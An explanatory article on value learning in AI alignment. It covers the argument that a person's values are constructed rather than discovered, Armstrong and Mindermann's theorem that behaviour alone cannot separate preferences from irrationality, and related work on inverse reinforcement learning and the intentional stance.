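# Value learning that treats human values as constructed, not discovered

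## Value learning and the claim that there are no true values to find

Value learning means having an AI system work out what people want from what they choose, say and correct, instead of giving it a finished objective. It is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people would wish. A programmer can write a complete objective for chess, since the rules define a win, but nobody can write one for a system that runs a household or advises a patient, because people care about far more than anyone can list in advance. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) uses the term similarly, for automatically turning human values into something a computer can work with.

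Some researchers who want value learning to succeed deny that there is already a definite answer for the learner to find, though talk of "working out what people want" suggests there is. In their view, a person has many wants, some conflicting and some half-formed, and no fact about the person settles what those wants add up to. Values are discovered if facts fix them before anyone chooses a learning method, and constructed if the method itself partly determines them.

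### What a learner could make of one smoker

Ruth smokes. After lunch she wants a cigarette, but she also wishes she didn't want one. The craving is an ordinary preference, about what happens in the world. The wish is a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have or how to combine them. If Ruth doesn't smoke the cigarette but still craves it, her wish is unsatisfied. A pill that removed the craving would satisfy the wish.

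A utility function assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. If Ruth's assigns 5 to an afternoon with a cigarette and 3 to an afternoon without, a system that maximizes it will help her smoke. Only the comparisons matter, so multiplying every number by ten would not change what the system does. A reward function scores each step instead, for example +2 for each cigarette and −1 for each breathless climb up the stairs. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which behaviour collects the most reward over time.

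Inverse reinforcement learning, as Spizzirri (2025) describes it in *The Specification Trap*, starts from behaviour and infers the reward function that would make that behaviour optimal. If Ruth buys a packet of cigarettes every morning for a month, the obvious inference is that cigarettes carry a high reward for her, but she may also have an addiction that defeats her real aims, or have badly misjudged the risk. Spizzirri notes that choosing one option over another may express a deep commitment, a whim, conformity or a misunderstanding, and that the record looks the same in each case. The researcher Stuart Armstrong co-wrote a proof that behaviour alone is not enough to separate a person's preferences from her irrationality.

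Two other methods gather evidence differently. In an assistance game, the system treats the person's utility function as unknown and learns about it by interacting with her. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs from a language model, a second model learns to predict which output they prefer, and developers train the language model to produce outputs that score well on those predictions. Spizzirri calls reinforcement learning from human feedback the industry standard and says companies have largely moved past the other two methods.

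Much of the work on value learning assumes that each person has a settled set of values to recover. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a clear example. The learner first finds out how each option scores on each value. Then, assuming that a person's choices are rational, it uses them to identify the rule by which that person combines the values. The example rule is 2x + y, which counts the first value double. Suppose x is health, y is pleasure, and a cigarette scores −1 on health and +1 on pleasure. If Ruth's rule is 2x + y, the cigarette scores −1 overall, so she should abstain. If she smokes anyway, a learner that assumes her choices are rational must conclude that she has some other rule, such as x + 2y, which gives the cigarette +1. It cannot conclude that she chose badly by her own standards.

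*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) scored 94 papers on value alignment against a list of questions. It found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% let preferences stand in for them, and 87% used some form of utility maximization. A high share for utility maximization was close to guaranteed, because the sample came from papers that cite four well-known works on training with human preferences and feedback. The 79% figure also needs some care, because two readers agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value at all, which is modestly better than chance given how lopsided the answers were. Still, the survey supports the limited conclusion that most of these papers do not ask whether a fact about someone's values exists, so they hardly defend the assumption that one does.

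### Moral realism and anti-realism

Moral realists hold that moral claims report facts and that some of them are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) compares the claim that Nigel ought to keep his promise with the claim that Nyx is a black cat, since each purports to report a fact. Many realists add that moral facts hold whatever anyone thinks of them, and "realism" has that stronger sense here. The view is attractive because it makes the wrongness of slavery independent of taste or custom, and moral progress a matter of getting closer to the truth. The oldest objection is that people disagree widely and deeply about morality. *Against Coercion* (2026) describes a realist hope about AI. It makes no difference whether a human or an AI proves a theorem, so if moral truths are like mathematical ones, a capable system has a decent chance of finding them by itself.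 Spizzirri grants that under realism alignment would become a problem of estimation, but he adds that realists disagree radically over what the moral facts are. Realism also provides no way to check whether a learner has found those facts or has only absorbed a biased sample of human behaviour.

Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts of this independent kind. Noncognitivists think that "stealing is wrong" expresses something closer to disapproval than a claim about what is true. Error theorists think that moral judgments do make such claims but are never true, much as an atheist regards claims about God. Non-objectivists accept moral facts but hold that these depend on us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* explains this last position with a diamond, which is carbon whatever anyone thinks but would no longer be worth $1,000 if everyone thought it worth less.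 People can still know the price or get it wrong, so anti-realism does not have to mean that anything goes.

### Two separate claims

A sceptic about "true values" might mean that no moral facts bind everyone, or that no fact fixes what a single person values. These claims are easily confused, but someone can accept either without the other. An error theorist, who believes that morality is entirely mistaken, may still believe that a perfect brain scan would reveal exactly what a person prefers. A realist may believe that cruelty is wrong for everyone, but that a particular person's attitude to cigarettes is muddled and has no single correct resolution.

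The programs that treat values as constructed rest on the claim that a single person has no true values to find, which is separate from non-realism about morality. Stuart Armstrong does not keep the two very strictly apart. In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), an interview about the research agenda he published that year while at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he described his assumptions as those of a moral non-realist. But his method takes one person at a time, and that person's strong meta-preferences override Armstrong's defaults. A committed moral realist could go through it and remain a realist.

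Armstrong writes that the utility function his agenda aims at will be "constructed, rather than deduced or discovered". His reason is partly practical. Theories on which a unique function exists offer no effective way to find it, and he thinks it dangerous to build a powerful system on the assumption that someone will find it. This does not prove that no such function exists.

He does not think that everything about a person's values has to be constructed. In the interview he located preferences in the small mental models people use to judge one situation better than another, and he thought scientists could study these models empirically. If a researcher claims that a pattern of brain activity represents hunger, but the pattern actually predicts sexual behavior, the claim is wrong. So if we assume these models are the right place to look, the parts of a person's values can be discovered,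 but the whole still has to be constructed.

Armstrong's argument that there is no complete set of human values to find starts from four features of those values: they are contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined. He regards the first three as relatively easy to handle and underdefinition as the hard one. His example is an elected leader who begins to act in authoritarian ways. People think they should resist tyranny but put up with normal democratic politics until the next election, and this case partly fits both categories. Many have never considered such a situation, so, he says, they do not have a preference about it yet. The preference they form will depend on things like the order in which they hear the facts. A powerful AI could produce many far stranger situations.

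Charlie Steiner, the position's other main author, made the claim more sharply in 2021, at the start of a series of essays on Goodhart's law (the observation that optimizing a proxy makes it diverge from what it stood for). He denied that there are "True Values hidden inside people" which researchers merely have trouble reaching. He called getting any values out of a human being "a theory-laden act of inference" that depends on decisions such as which atoms count as part of the person, and what to do when she says different things at different times. For Steiner, even the pieces from which values are constructed depend on how one chooses to interpret the person.

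Two value-learning methods can agree on every fact about a person and still give different answers. Suppose Ruth's craving for cigarettes has strength 3, her concern for her health has strength 2, and the learner knows both figures exactly, along with her wish not to want cigarettes. One method compares the strengths and lets her smoke. Another doubles the weight of whatever her meta-preferences endorse, which raises health to 4, and steers her away from smoking. More data about Ruth's cravings will not settle the disagreement, because the methods already agree about those. One could object that the difficulties of inferring values might show only that true values are hard to find, not that they don't exist, but this objection is weaker against a case like Ruth's than against a list of difficulties.

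Calling one of them correct requires a normative assumption, a premise about what counts as a person's preference that observation cannot supply. Someone who still believes in a true answer needs to explain what further fact picks out the right method. That fact might be what Ruth would conclude after long reflection, or some pattern in her values that any competent learner would find. Both ideas have serious defenders, and the argument from Ruth's case does not refute them, but it does put the burden of proof on their defenders.

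"Constructed" does not mean "arbitrary", either. Armstrong accepts that a result can be wrong from the standpoint of the person it started from, if it strongly contradicts what she would want. For example, nothing in Ruth's mind supports a function on which she longs to take up cigars. The evidence rules out many answers but still allows several.

### The choices, and what admitting them costs

Any method that gets from Ruth to a usable answer has to decide:

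- what counts as evidence of her preferences;
- which model of her to use in reading that evidence;
- how to resolve conflicts, including those between preferences and meta-preferences;
- what form the result takes;
- how far the learner may influence her while it learns.

A learner that claims to discover Ruth's values makes these choices too. The method with the rule 2x + y assumes that her choices are rational and that a combination of scores is the right form for her values. Even the units it uses for health and pleasure affect the numbers. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that one could ask a person to make infinitely many comparisons, and that selecting a few already requires a theory of what values are. It recommends admitting this dependence openly, and Armstrong does the same. "Any method has to make a lot of choices," he told his interviewer, and he writes down as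 many of his own as he can so that other people can see them and object.

This benefit has a drawback, which came out when the interviewer raised *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton argues that general methods with more computing power have tended to beat systems into which people built their own knowledge, which raises the question of why researchers should write human assumptions into value learning. Armstrong answered that in a game or an image-recognition task, the researcher can compare the outcome with the goal. For a person's values, "There is no ideal outcome to compare with." This defends his assumptions, since data cannot replace them, but it also means that data cannot show them to be mistaken in the usual way.

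Spizzirri raises a different objection. Meta-preferences cannot always settle conflicts between values, because they are values too and can themselves conflict. Ruth may want to be rid of her craving and also want to be less severe with herself. Either a further rule decides between these wishes and itself needs justification, or the designer stops at a choice that nothing justifies. Armstrong's agenda does the second, using default procedures so that the process always returns an answer. Much of the disagreement between Armstrong and his critics is about whether such a default is a sensible convention or an imposition on Ruth.

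Armstrong gave the full program about a 10% chance of being a possible route to safe AI, and a 95% chance of yielding ideas useful to other approaches. By the time of AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, he had moved to a company, Aligned AI, and to a different line of research. That move is poor evidence against the argument, which needs testing on its merits. The practical question is whether value learning becomes more or less workable when designers admit the choices they make. They give up the hope of checking the result against a person's true values, but gain a set of assumptions that others can examine and dispute.

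## Why behaviour cannot settle what a person wants

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann prove that behaviour alone does not separate a person's preferences from her irrationality. Without further assumptions, even a system that knew what she would do in every situation could conclude nothing about what she wants.

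Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Rescaling every reward is harmless, and when two reward functions recommend the same behaviour in one setting, a learner can often tell them apart by observing the person in others. The ambiguity in this paper arises once the learner allows that people make mistakes, and no amount of observation removes it.

### A person as a planner and a reward

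The model contains situations, the actions available in each, and rules that determine how one situation leads to the next. A reward function R represents what a person wants by giving every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. A policy π specifies which action she takes in each situation. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes her good sense, biases and weakness of will. A person is then a pair (p, R), and her behaviour is the policy p(R).

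To make the learner's job as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann give it a person's whole policy π, including what she would do in situations that never arise or when someone manipulates her. Observing her would therefore teach the learner nothing new. It only has to split π into a planner p and a reward function R, but every pair with p(R) = π fits the evidence perfectly.

Theorem 1 is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof takes two lines:

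- Let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function goes into it.
- Then p(R) = π.

The proof uses no property of R, so R could be any reward function. The second half of the theorem is that any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function.

A planner that ignores its input seems like a cheat, and most of the paper is about whether a preference for simple explanations could rule it out.

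### Three bad explanations of a man who takes the cake

Every day after lunch a waiter offers Karl a slice of cake, and Karl always takes it. In this one situation he has two possible actions, take or decline, and his policy is "take". The table lists three explanations of this policy that Armstrong and Mindermann would call degenerate, followed by one that a friend of Karl's might offer. The friend's numbers are only an illustration.

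| Explanation | Reward for taking | Reward for leaving | How the planner chooses | What a helper that maximizes the reward does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 | 0 | Takes the cake whatever the rewards are | Has no reason to do anything |
| Greedy planner, reward for whatever Karl does | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest immediate reward | Makes sure Karl gets cake |
| Anti-greedy planner, the same reward reversed | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest immediate reward | Keeps cake away from Karl |
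| The friend's account | 0.2 | 0.5 | Overrates whatever is in front of him | Helps Karl skip dessert |

All four predict that Karl takes the cake. The same constructions can explain everything a person does over a lifetime. For any policy π, let R_π assign 1 to the action π prescribes in each situation and 0 to every other action. The greedy planner p_g, applied to R_π, reproduces the policy exactly, and on this account the person has never made a mistake. The planner −p treats every reward as its negative, so −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p_g(−R_π) = p_g(R_π) = π, which explains the same behaviour as that of a person who always chooses the action they value least.

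### What a wrong guess can cost

Regret measures how much worse a policy does than the best one available. Write V(π, R) for the total reward that policy π can expect under R, and V*(R) for the most that any policy could expect. The regret of π under R is V*(R) − V(π, R). The bound in the paper is

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

For any policy a system follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible for any policy under any reward function.

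Suppose a helper in Karl's kitchen must either serve the cake or hide it. If serving is worth 1 and hiding is worth −1, then hiding has a regret of 2, the largest possible here. If the values are swapped, serving has a regret of 2. A helper that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 in both cases, half the maximum. Any other odds would raise the expected regret in one of the two cases.

The bound covers only the worst case and includes reward functions that no human has, so it does not predict that a real system would do this badly. It was also not entirely new, because Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved the same kind of result in 2017 for a system that sees a corrupted version of its reward. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2018, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, pointed this out and advised Armstrong and Mindermann to put more weight on their argument about simplicity,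 which was new.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question.

Any program that describes a compatible pair (p, R) can produce π with one more short step, applying p to R, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π itself. Adding a line or two to the shortest program for π is enough to build the indifferent planner ("ignore the reward and do this") or R_π ("score 1 if π does this, otherwise 0"). The greedy planner is a short loop that looks for the highest score. Karl's three bad explanations are therefore barely more complex than a description of what he does, which puts them among the simplest compatible explanations.

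The reversed pair (−p, −R) is a separate problem because, for any (p, R), it produces the same behaviour and needs only two extra minus signs. Even if the friend's account of Karl were the simplest, there would be another about as simple, in which Karl wants the exact opposite and always fails to get it.

Program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the friend's account and every other explanation is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which steps such as negating a pair or applying a planner to a reward take short programs. They concede that what makes a language reasonable is an open problem, and that complexities in two languages can differ by an arbitrarily large constant. This is a real gap in the argument, but it is hard to exploit without circular reasoning,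 because anyone who picks a language for making human-looking explanations short has already decided which explanations look human.

Other measures of simplicity also fail. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero everywhere, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy pair. Counting running time as well as length seems to penalize the greedy pair, which runs π once for every possible action, but an appendix avoids this penalty with a planner that detects this construction and runs π only once. In an introductory note to *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong's blog version of the result, Rohin Shah cautioned that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He thought it suggestive, but not conclusive, about the techniques that machine-learning engineers use to favour simple models.

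The paper also argues, but does not prove, that the sensible pair is complex. Dan Ariely and colleagues found that the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person has to state how strong each such bias is in every situation. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and when Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued with participants about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, some changed their minds. An account of Karl's biases therefore includes its writer's judgments about what counts as a mistake, which cannot be inferred from Karl's behaviour. The NeurIPS reviewer first objected that the paper had not justified this step, then found the authors' explanation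 convincing and raised the score. The complexity claim remains a conjecture, but the problem of the reversed pair does not depend on it.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post by Armstrong, argues that two accounts of a person's preferences can predict identical behaviour and still lead to vastly different results once an AI system maximizes them. In physics, by contrast, a tie between theories that make identical predictions is harmless. Engineers could use general relativity or a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity requires, and they would get the same results. A commenter on the post gave the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning and has never tried heroin. On one account, drinking coffee is a mistake caused by some limitation. On another, the mistake is not trying heroin, since anyone who tried it would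 go on wanting it. A system using the first account would help the person drink less coffee, while a system using the second would bring them heroin.

### Normative assumptions

When several reward functions fit a person's behaviour equally well, a learner needs a normative assumption to choose between them. By this, Armstrong and Mindermann mean beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. To work out how likely behaviour π is if a person wants R, the learner has to add up P(π | R, p) × P(p) over all planners p, and it cannot get the weights P(p) from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as an instance of David Hume's point that claims about what ought to be do not follow from claims about what is alone. Spizzirri applies Hume's point to the assumption that human values form a utility function at all, which he calls a normative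 commitment disguised as a modelling choice.

The most common normative assumption in the field is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality. Under this assumption, a person chooses each action with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value, so better actions are more likely but mistakes happen. If Karl took the cake on nine days out of ten, a learner using this rule would calculate that taking it was worth ln 9, or about 2.2 units, more than leaving it. The rule excludes the indifferent and anti-greedy planners. It also rules out the friend's account, because it implies that a person who gives in to temptation nearly every day wants to give in.

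Other assumptions are closer to common sense, such as that choices made under threat do not show what a person wants, or that later regret is evidence of a mistake. People rely on assumptions like these whenever they judge one another, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour.

One commenter on Armstrong's post thought the theorem unimportant because plenty of natural assumptions are available. The commenter had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of committing self-harm, which seemed enough to rule out the reversed reward function. But a reversed planner with a reversed reward predicts the sandwich too. The premise that the commenter did not want to be stabbed rules out the reversed reward, and that premise did not come from behaviour. Armstrong accepted that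 a few obvious constraints rule out many reward functions, but argued that so many bad ones remain that excluding them all amounts to writing the right one by hand. He added that he did not want to abandon inverse reinforcement learning and that his research agenda was an attempt to define the missing assumptions. The theorem does not settle this dispute, because it shows only that some assumption is necessary, not how much must be assumed.

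### Learning the biases from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to assume as little as possible about a demonstrator's biases by training a neural network to act as the planner and learn the biases from data. The demonstrators were simulated agents moving around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some were short-sighted, some were overconfident, and some discounted the future in a way that made them give in to nearby temptations. For each method, the researchers planned optimally with the inferred reward function and measured how much of the maximum true reward that plan collected.

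Averaged over all the demonstrators, a fixed assumption of perfect rationality led to 67% of the maximum reward, and a fixed assumption of noisy rationality led to 80%. One learning method started the planner as an optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and reward together, and reached 86%. Another received the true rewards for 7,000 tasks before inferring the rest, and reached 90%. Joint training without the optimal starting point or the true rewards reached 2.6%.

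That last network was nevertheless the best predictor of behaviour. On new grids it predicted a perfectly rational demonstrator's moves 72% of the time, against 64% for the version that started from optimality, and it also predicted the short-sighted and overconfident agents better. Its score on rewards was the same 2.6% for every kind of demonstrator, which suggests that all the information had gone into the planner and none into the reward, much like the indifferent explanation of Karl. An engineer who chose between the two networks by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that was worse at inferring rewards.

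When the demonstrator was optimal, Shah and colleagues found that an exact planning model recovered 98% of the reward and their learned planners about 87%. They concluded that the approximations in neural planning lost more reward than learning the biases gained. That comparison favours the exact model because its assumption of an optimal demonstrator was correct. When the demonstrator was noisily rational, the exact model recovered only 9%, while the planner trained on known rewards recovered 91%. The researchers knew the true rewards because they had written them for the simulation. For a real person, somebody would have to supply the 7,000 known rewards, which means stating what she wants.

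### When an assumption is slightly wrong

No simple rule describes human decision-making exactly, so it matters how much damage a small error in the planner does. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the assumption of perfect optimality tolerates no error, while noisy rationality tolerates many kinds. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the size of the errors and concludes that very mild departures from the assumed model can produce very large mistakes in the inferred reward.

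*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports more hopeful results. It identifies conditions under which a better model of the person always gives a better estimate of her rewards, and in simulations where those conditions probably held, small errors in the model did little harm. The two findings are compatible, since one describes what can go wrong and the other what happens when certain conditions hold. Simulated biases cannot show whether real people meet those conditions, which has to be tested empirically. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) think that nobody will ever build an error-free model of human behaviour, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

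Even with a correct model of how a person plans, their behaviour leaves some ambiguity about what they want. Suppose Karl's reward function gave him a bonus for entering a café and took it back, adjusted for the delay, when he left. This would give him no new reason to do anything, so his choices cannot show whether his reward function includes the bonus. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general theorem that, when the planner and the workings of the environment are known, behaviour determines the reward function only up to adjustments of this kind.

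*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices alone do not determine a person's rewards, beliefs about consequences and patience all at once. A guest who declines cake may dislike it, may wrongly believe that it contains nuts, or may care a great deal about her health next year. Economists deal with this by assuming that one of the unknowns is already known. In one example, a player who serves is assumed to earn 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing, which lets the researcher estimate the player's beliefs. That assumption is reasonable for a professional match, but it would mislead anyone studying a father who plays against his small daughter and may not be trying to win.

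### What different assumptions allow a learner to infer

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study a person who is still finding out what she likes, such as a new subscriber to a film service who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. If an observer assumes only that her average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero over time, it can do almost as well as she does by predicting that her favourite is whatever she picked last. But under this assumption no method is guaranteed to recover how much she likes each genre (its reward), because for every method there is some learner for whom the total error keeps growing in proportion to time. If the observer assumes instead that she is noisily rational and that her own estimates converge on the truth, then how often she picks each genre reveals its reward, provided that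 the observer knows how noisy her choices are and fixes the total of the rewards by convention.

Language-model companies face a similar problem with the comparisons they collect from human raters. The usual method assumes that two answers are about equally good if raters split almost evenly between them. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that the difference may be large but hard to notice, as when a fluent answer contains a subtle error. In his model, the log-odds of choosing one answer over another are η + βΔ, where Δ is the difference in value that careful thought would reveal, β is how much attention the rater gives it, and η is any default pull, for example towards longer answers. He proves that, given suitable defaults, any set of rewards fits any set of comparison probabilities. The default term plays the same role here as the planner did for Karl.

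The usual method can also rank answers wrongly when most raters pick the better answer in every pair. Suppose they do so for answers A, B and C, which are really worth 2, 1 and 0, but notice the gap between B and C far more readily than the other gaps. Xing shows that the standard fit then ranks B above A. He also looked for signs of uneven attention in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models, and found that no single score per model could account for the votes (p = 0.008). The misfit was small, and pooling voters with different tastes could also have caused it.

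Extra measurements do help. In a separate experiment, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference, but their average response time fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest gaps. The experimenters could interpret those times because they had set the angles themselves and knew the true differences. Nobody has that knowledge of a person's wants, so treating a slow answer as a close call requires another assumption about the planner.

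### Whether the theorem shows that there are no values

The theorem concerns what follows from a policy, and two people could behave identically in every situation while differing internally. The paper itself refers to a "true decomposition" that a learner cannot pick out. The theorem therefore does not support the opening claim of Armstrong's blog post, "Humans have no values… nor do any agent", which he qualifies only afterwards by adding that strong assumptions about their rationality change this.

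An appendix to the paper shows how looking inside a person's head could help. Alice, playing poker against Bob, holds a very strong hand and calls. She may want his money, or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win. If she wants money, she has judged from the cards that she will probably win. If she wants Bob, she has judged from his confident manner that she will probably lose. Her call fits both explanations, but examining the procedure in her head could show whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann note that this works only if the observer already knows what the parts of the procedure stand for, which is difficult to work out in a human brain.

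Armstrong's post describes a less encouraging case. A simple agent keeps pressing one of two buttons, and switches to the other whenever somebody presses a third button, marked X. It may like the first button and undergo something like brain surgery when X is pressed, or like the second and be freed to press it, or enjoy whichever button it is currently pressing. Its entire program is known, so further inspection cannot show which is true. A commenter proposed asking whether the switch damages the agent's evolutionary fitness. That would settle the question only if people want whatever increases their evolutionary fitness, an assumption Armstrong and Mindermann reject as certainly false.

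Another commenter argued that if the agent was never built from a planner and a reward, no way of dividing it into the two is true, though some are useful. This is the better argument for the view that values are constructed, but it is a claim about how minds work, and the theorem is not evidence for or against it. Someone who believes that a person's values are there to be found can accept the proof and look for them in that person's brain, but must then say which features of a brain count as wanting something, as Armstrong does when he locates preferences in people's mental models.

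## Values that depend on the chosen model of the person

In *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last of his essays on Goodhart's law, Charlie Steiner argues that "knowing the exact state of my brain still leaves room for different inferences" about what he wants. To infer wants from a brain, an observer first has to describe it as something that wants things, and Steiner thinks there is more than one acceptable way to do so.

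In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong explains how this can happen by distinguishing three levels of knowledge about an agent. Someone with black-box knowledge can predict everything the agent does. Someone with white-box knowledge can also follow its algorithm step by step. Structured white-box knowledge adds labels showing which parts of the algorithm are beliefs, which are preferences and which select actions.

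Suppose a programmer has a robot's full source code, but with a random string in place of every name. She can see that one module passes information to another, but nothing in the code marks either as a belief. Armstrong points out that she could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" and keep the same diagram of how the modules connect. She could also treat both as channels that only pass information along, and label all the rest "action selector". That labelling is simpler than a sensible one because it has fewer boundaries to specify, so a rule that favours simplicity will tend to pick it.

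Armstrong's remedy is to add premises about what the labels mean. For example, preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, and a red face and shouting usually mean anger. Each premise rules out some labellings, but a person has to supply it. A commenter asked what happens if no part of the program corresponds to preferences, and onlookers instead calculate them from many parts at once. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting the robot, and that people interpret one another the same way.

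### Five choices about one smoker

Steiner lists five things an observer must decide before inferring what someone wants: what state the environment is in, which physical system to study, how to draw inferences from it, how to resolve conflicts, and how to extend the result to new contexts. Suppose a learner has a complete physical record of Ruth, the smoker who wishes she didn't crave cigarettes. After lunch she smokes with two colleagues in the yard behind her office.

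The learner has to model Ruth's environment by choosing which features of the yard she might be responding to. If it considers only the cigarettes, it will conclude that she goes out for nicotine. If it also considers the colleagues, it may conclude that she goes out for company, in which case a good helper would arrange a tea break. Facts can help a lot with this choice. For example, if Ruth stays at her desk whenever the colleagues are away, company is the better explanation.

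Ruth's blood contains nicotine, and years of smoking have changed her brain. If the learner counts these as part of Ruth, the craving is hers. If it treats the nicotine as an outside influence, the craving is more like a headache, and helping her means getting rid of it. A chemist could trace every molecule of nicotine and still not know which description to use.

Suppose the learner counts nicotine as part of the smoker. If it assumes she is noisily rational and looks at her choices, it will infer that she values cigarettes highly, because she buys a packet every morning. If it instead relies on what she says when a friend asks, it will infer that she wants to stop.

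A learner that accepts both kinds of evidence now has two conflicting preferences to reconcile. As before, if it follows the stronger preference, it lets Ruth smoke, and if it defers to her wish about her craving, it steers her away from smoking. A rule that gives each preference a turn might let her smoke on Fridays.

**New contexts.** Now suppose surgeons can offer Ruth mechanical lungs that smoke cannot damage. Steiner discussed a similar case in the comments on his *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*. He suggested that a person who wants to be healthy might be happy to become a cyborg, while a person who wants to preserve a particular kind of body would object. Ruth's concern could be described either way, and with present technology both descriptions imply the same choices. Once the operation exists, the first implies that she should have it and smoke freely,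 and the second that she should refuse it. Her past choices fit both descriptions, because she has never faced the question.

Two options at each of the five steps would give 32 combinations. Many of them lead to the same advice, but from the same record of Ruth, one produces a helper that buys her cigarettes, another a helper that invites her colleagues to tea, and a third a helper that hides her lighter.

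### The intentional stance

Steiner's view derives from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who coined the term "intentional stance" for a way of predicting behaviour. The observer treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. This works for people and for a program that plays Go. For planets, the observer can instead take the physical stance and predict their paths from the laws of physics.

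Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. Realism holds that having a belief is like having a virus, an internal matter of fact that an observer can get right or wrong. The view he called interpretationism holds that it is more like having style or talent. His own position drew on both. *Real Patterns* (1991) compares beliefs to centres of gravity. An engineer can be wrong about where a chair's centre of gravity is, even though sawing the chair open would not reveal it. For Dennett, beliefs and desires are real in the sense that an observer who uses them can describe and predict a person far more briefly than one who tracks every particle.

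Dennett accepted that if two interpretations explained a person's whole history equally well, no deeper fact would decide between them, but he thought such a tie extremely unlikely. Armstrong and Mindermann can always construct ties, though the comparison is a little unfair because Dennett assumes people are rational, which rules out a planner that ignores its reward. Steiner's rival interpretations of a reluctant addict are harder to dismiss because ordinary people use both.

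*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) defines mathematically what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent, and leaves open whether any further test makes it a true agent. That may be enough for prediction, but a learner that will act on Ruth's behalf needs more. Armstrong therefore describes a separate "preference stance" in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. It is meant to find out which preferences to satisfy, and it allows for an agent that pursues its preferences badly.

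In *The artificial intentional stance*, Steiner asks how an AI could acquire the human version of this stance. He argues that training for accurate prediction would push the system away from it, since the best way to predict a human body does not involve desires at all. A programmer also could not simply add a rule that people have desires. Someone who thinks of Ruth as wanting a strawberry also thinks of the strawberry as a thing to buy, wash and eat, so the AI would have to describe all of her surroundings in human terms. Steiner doubts that training for efficiency would solve this, and notes that people's own psychological theories have changed over history. He concludes that the AI should copy how people understand one another, which makes human opinion part of the specification.

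### Competent preferences

Steiner offers a partial test for which inferred preferences to take seriously. He calls a preference competent if attributing it to someone lets an observer reliably predict that person's actions across many situations. If he chooses two bananas over one every time, in many different settings, he competently prefers two. If his answer depends on the order in which he hears the arguments or on the wording of the question, the preference is incompetent, even if he reports it sincerely.

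He suggests one way to measure this: count the bits of information that a model of the person saves when predicting them, and subtract the bits needed to describe the model. Here is an illustration with invented figures. Guessing by coin toss whether Ruth smokes after lunch costs one bit a day, or 100 bits over 100 days. Model A, on which she wants a cigarette, is right 95% of the time and takes 20 bits to describe. Model B, on which she wants to stop but gives in unless her daughter is visiting, is right 98% of the time and takes 40 bits. If each model states its odds accurately, the results are:

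| Period | Model A: she wants a cigarette | Model B: she wants to stop but gives in |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 71 − 20 = 51 bits | 86 − 40 = 46 bits |
| 1,000 days | 714 − 20 = 694 bits | 859 − 40 = 819 bits |

Over 100 days Ruth competently wants to smoke, and over 1,000 days she competently wants to stop. Someone has to choose which period to use, because the facts about Ruth's days don't determine it.

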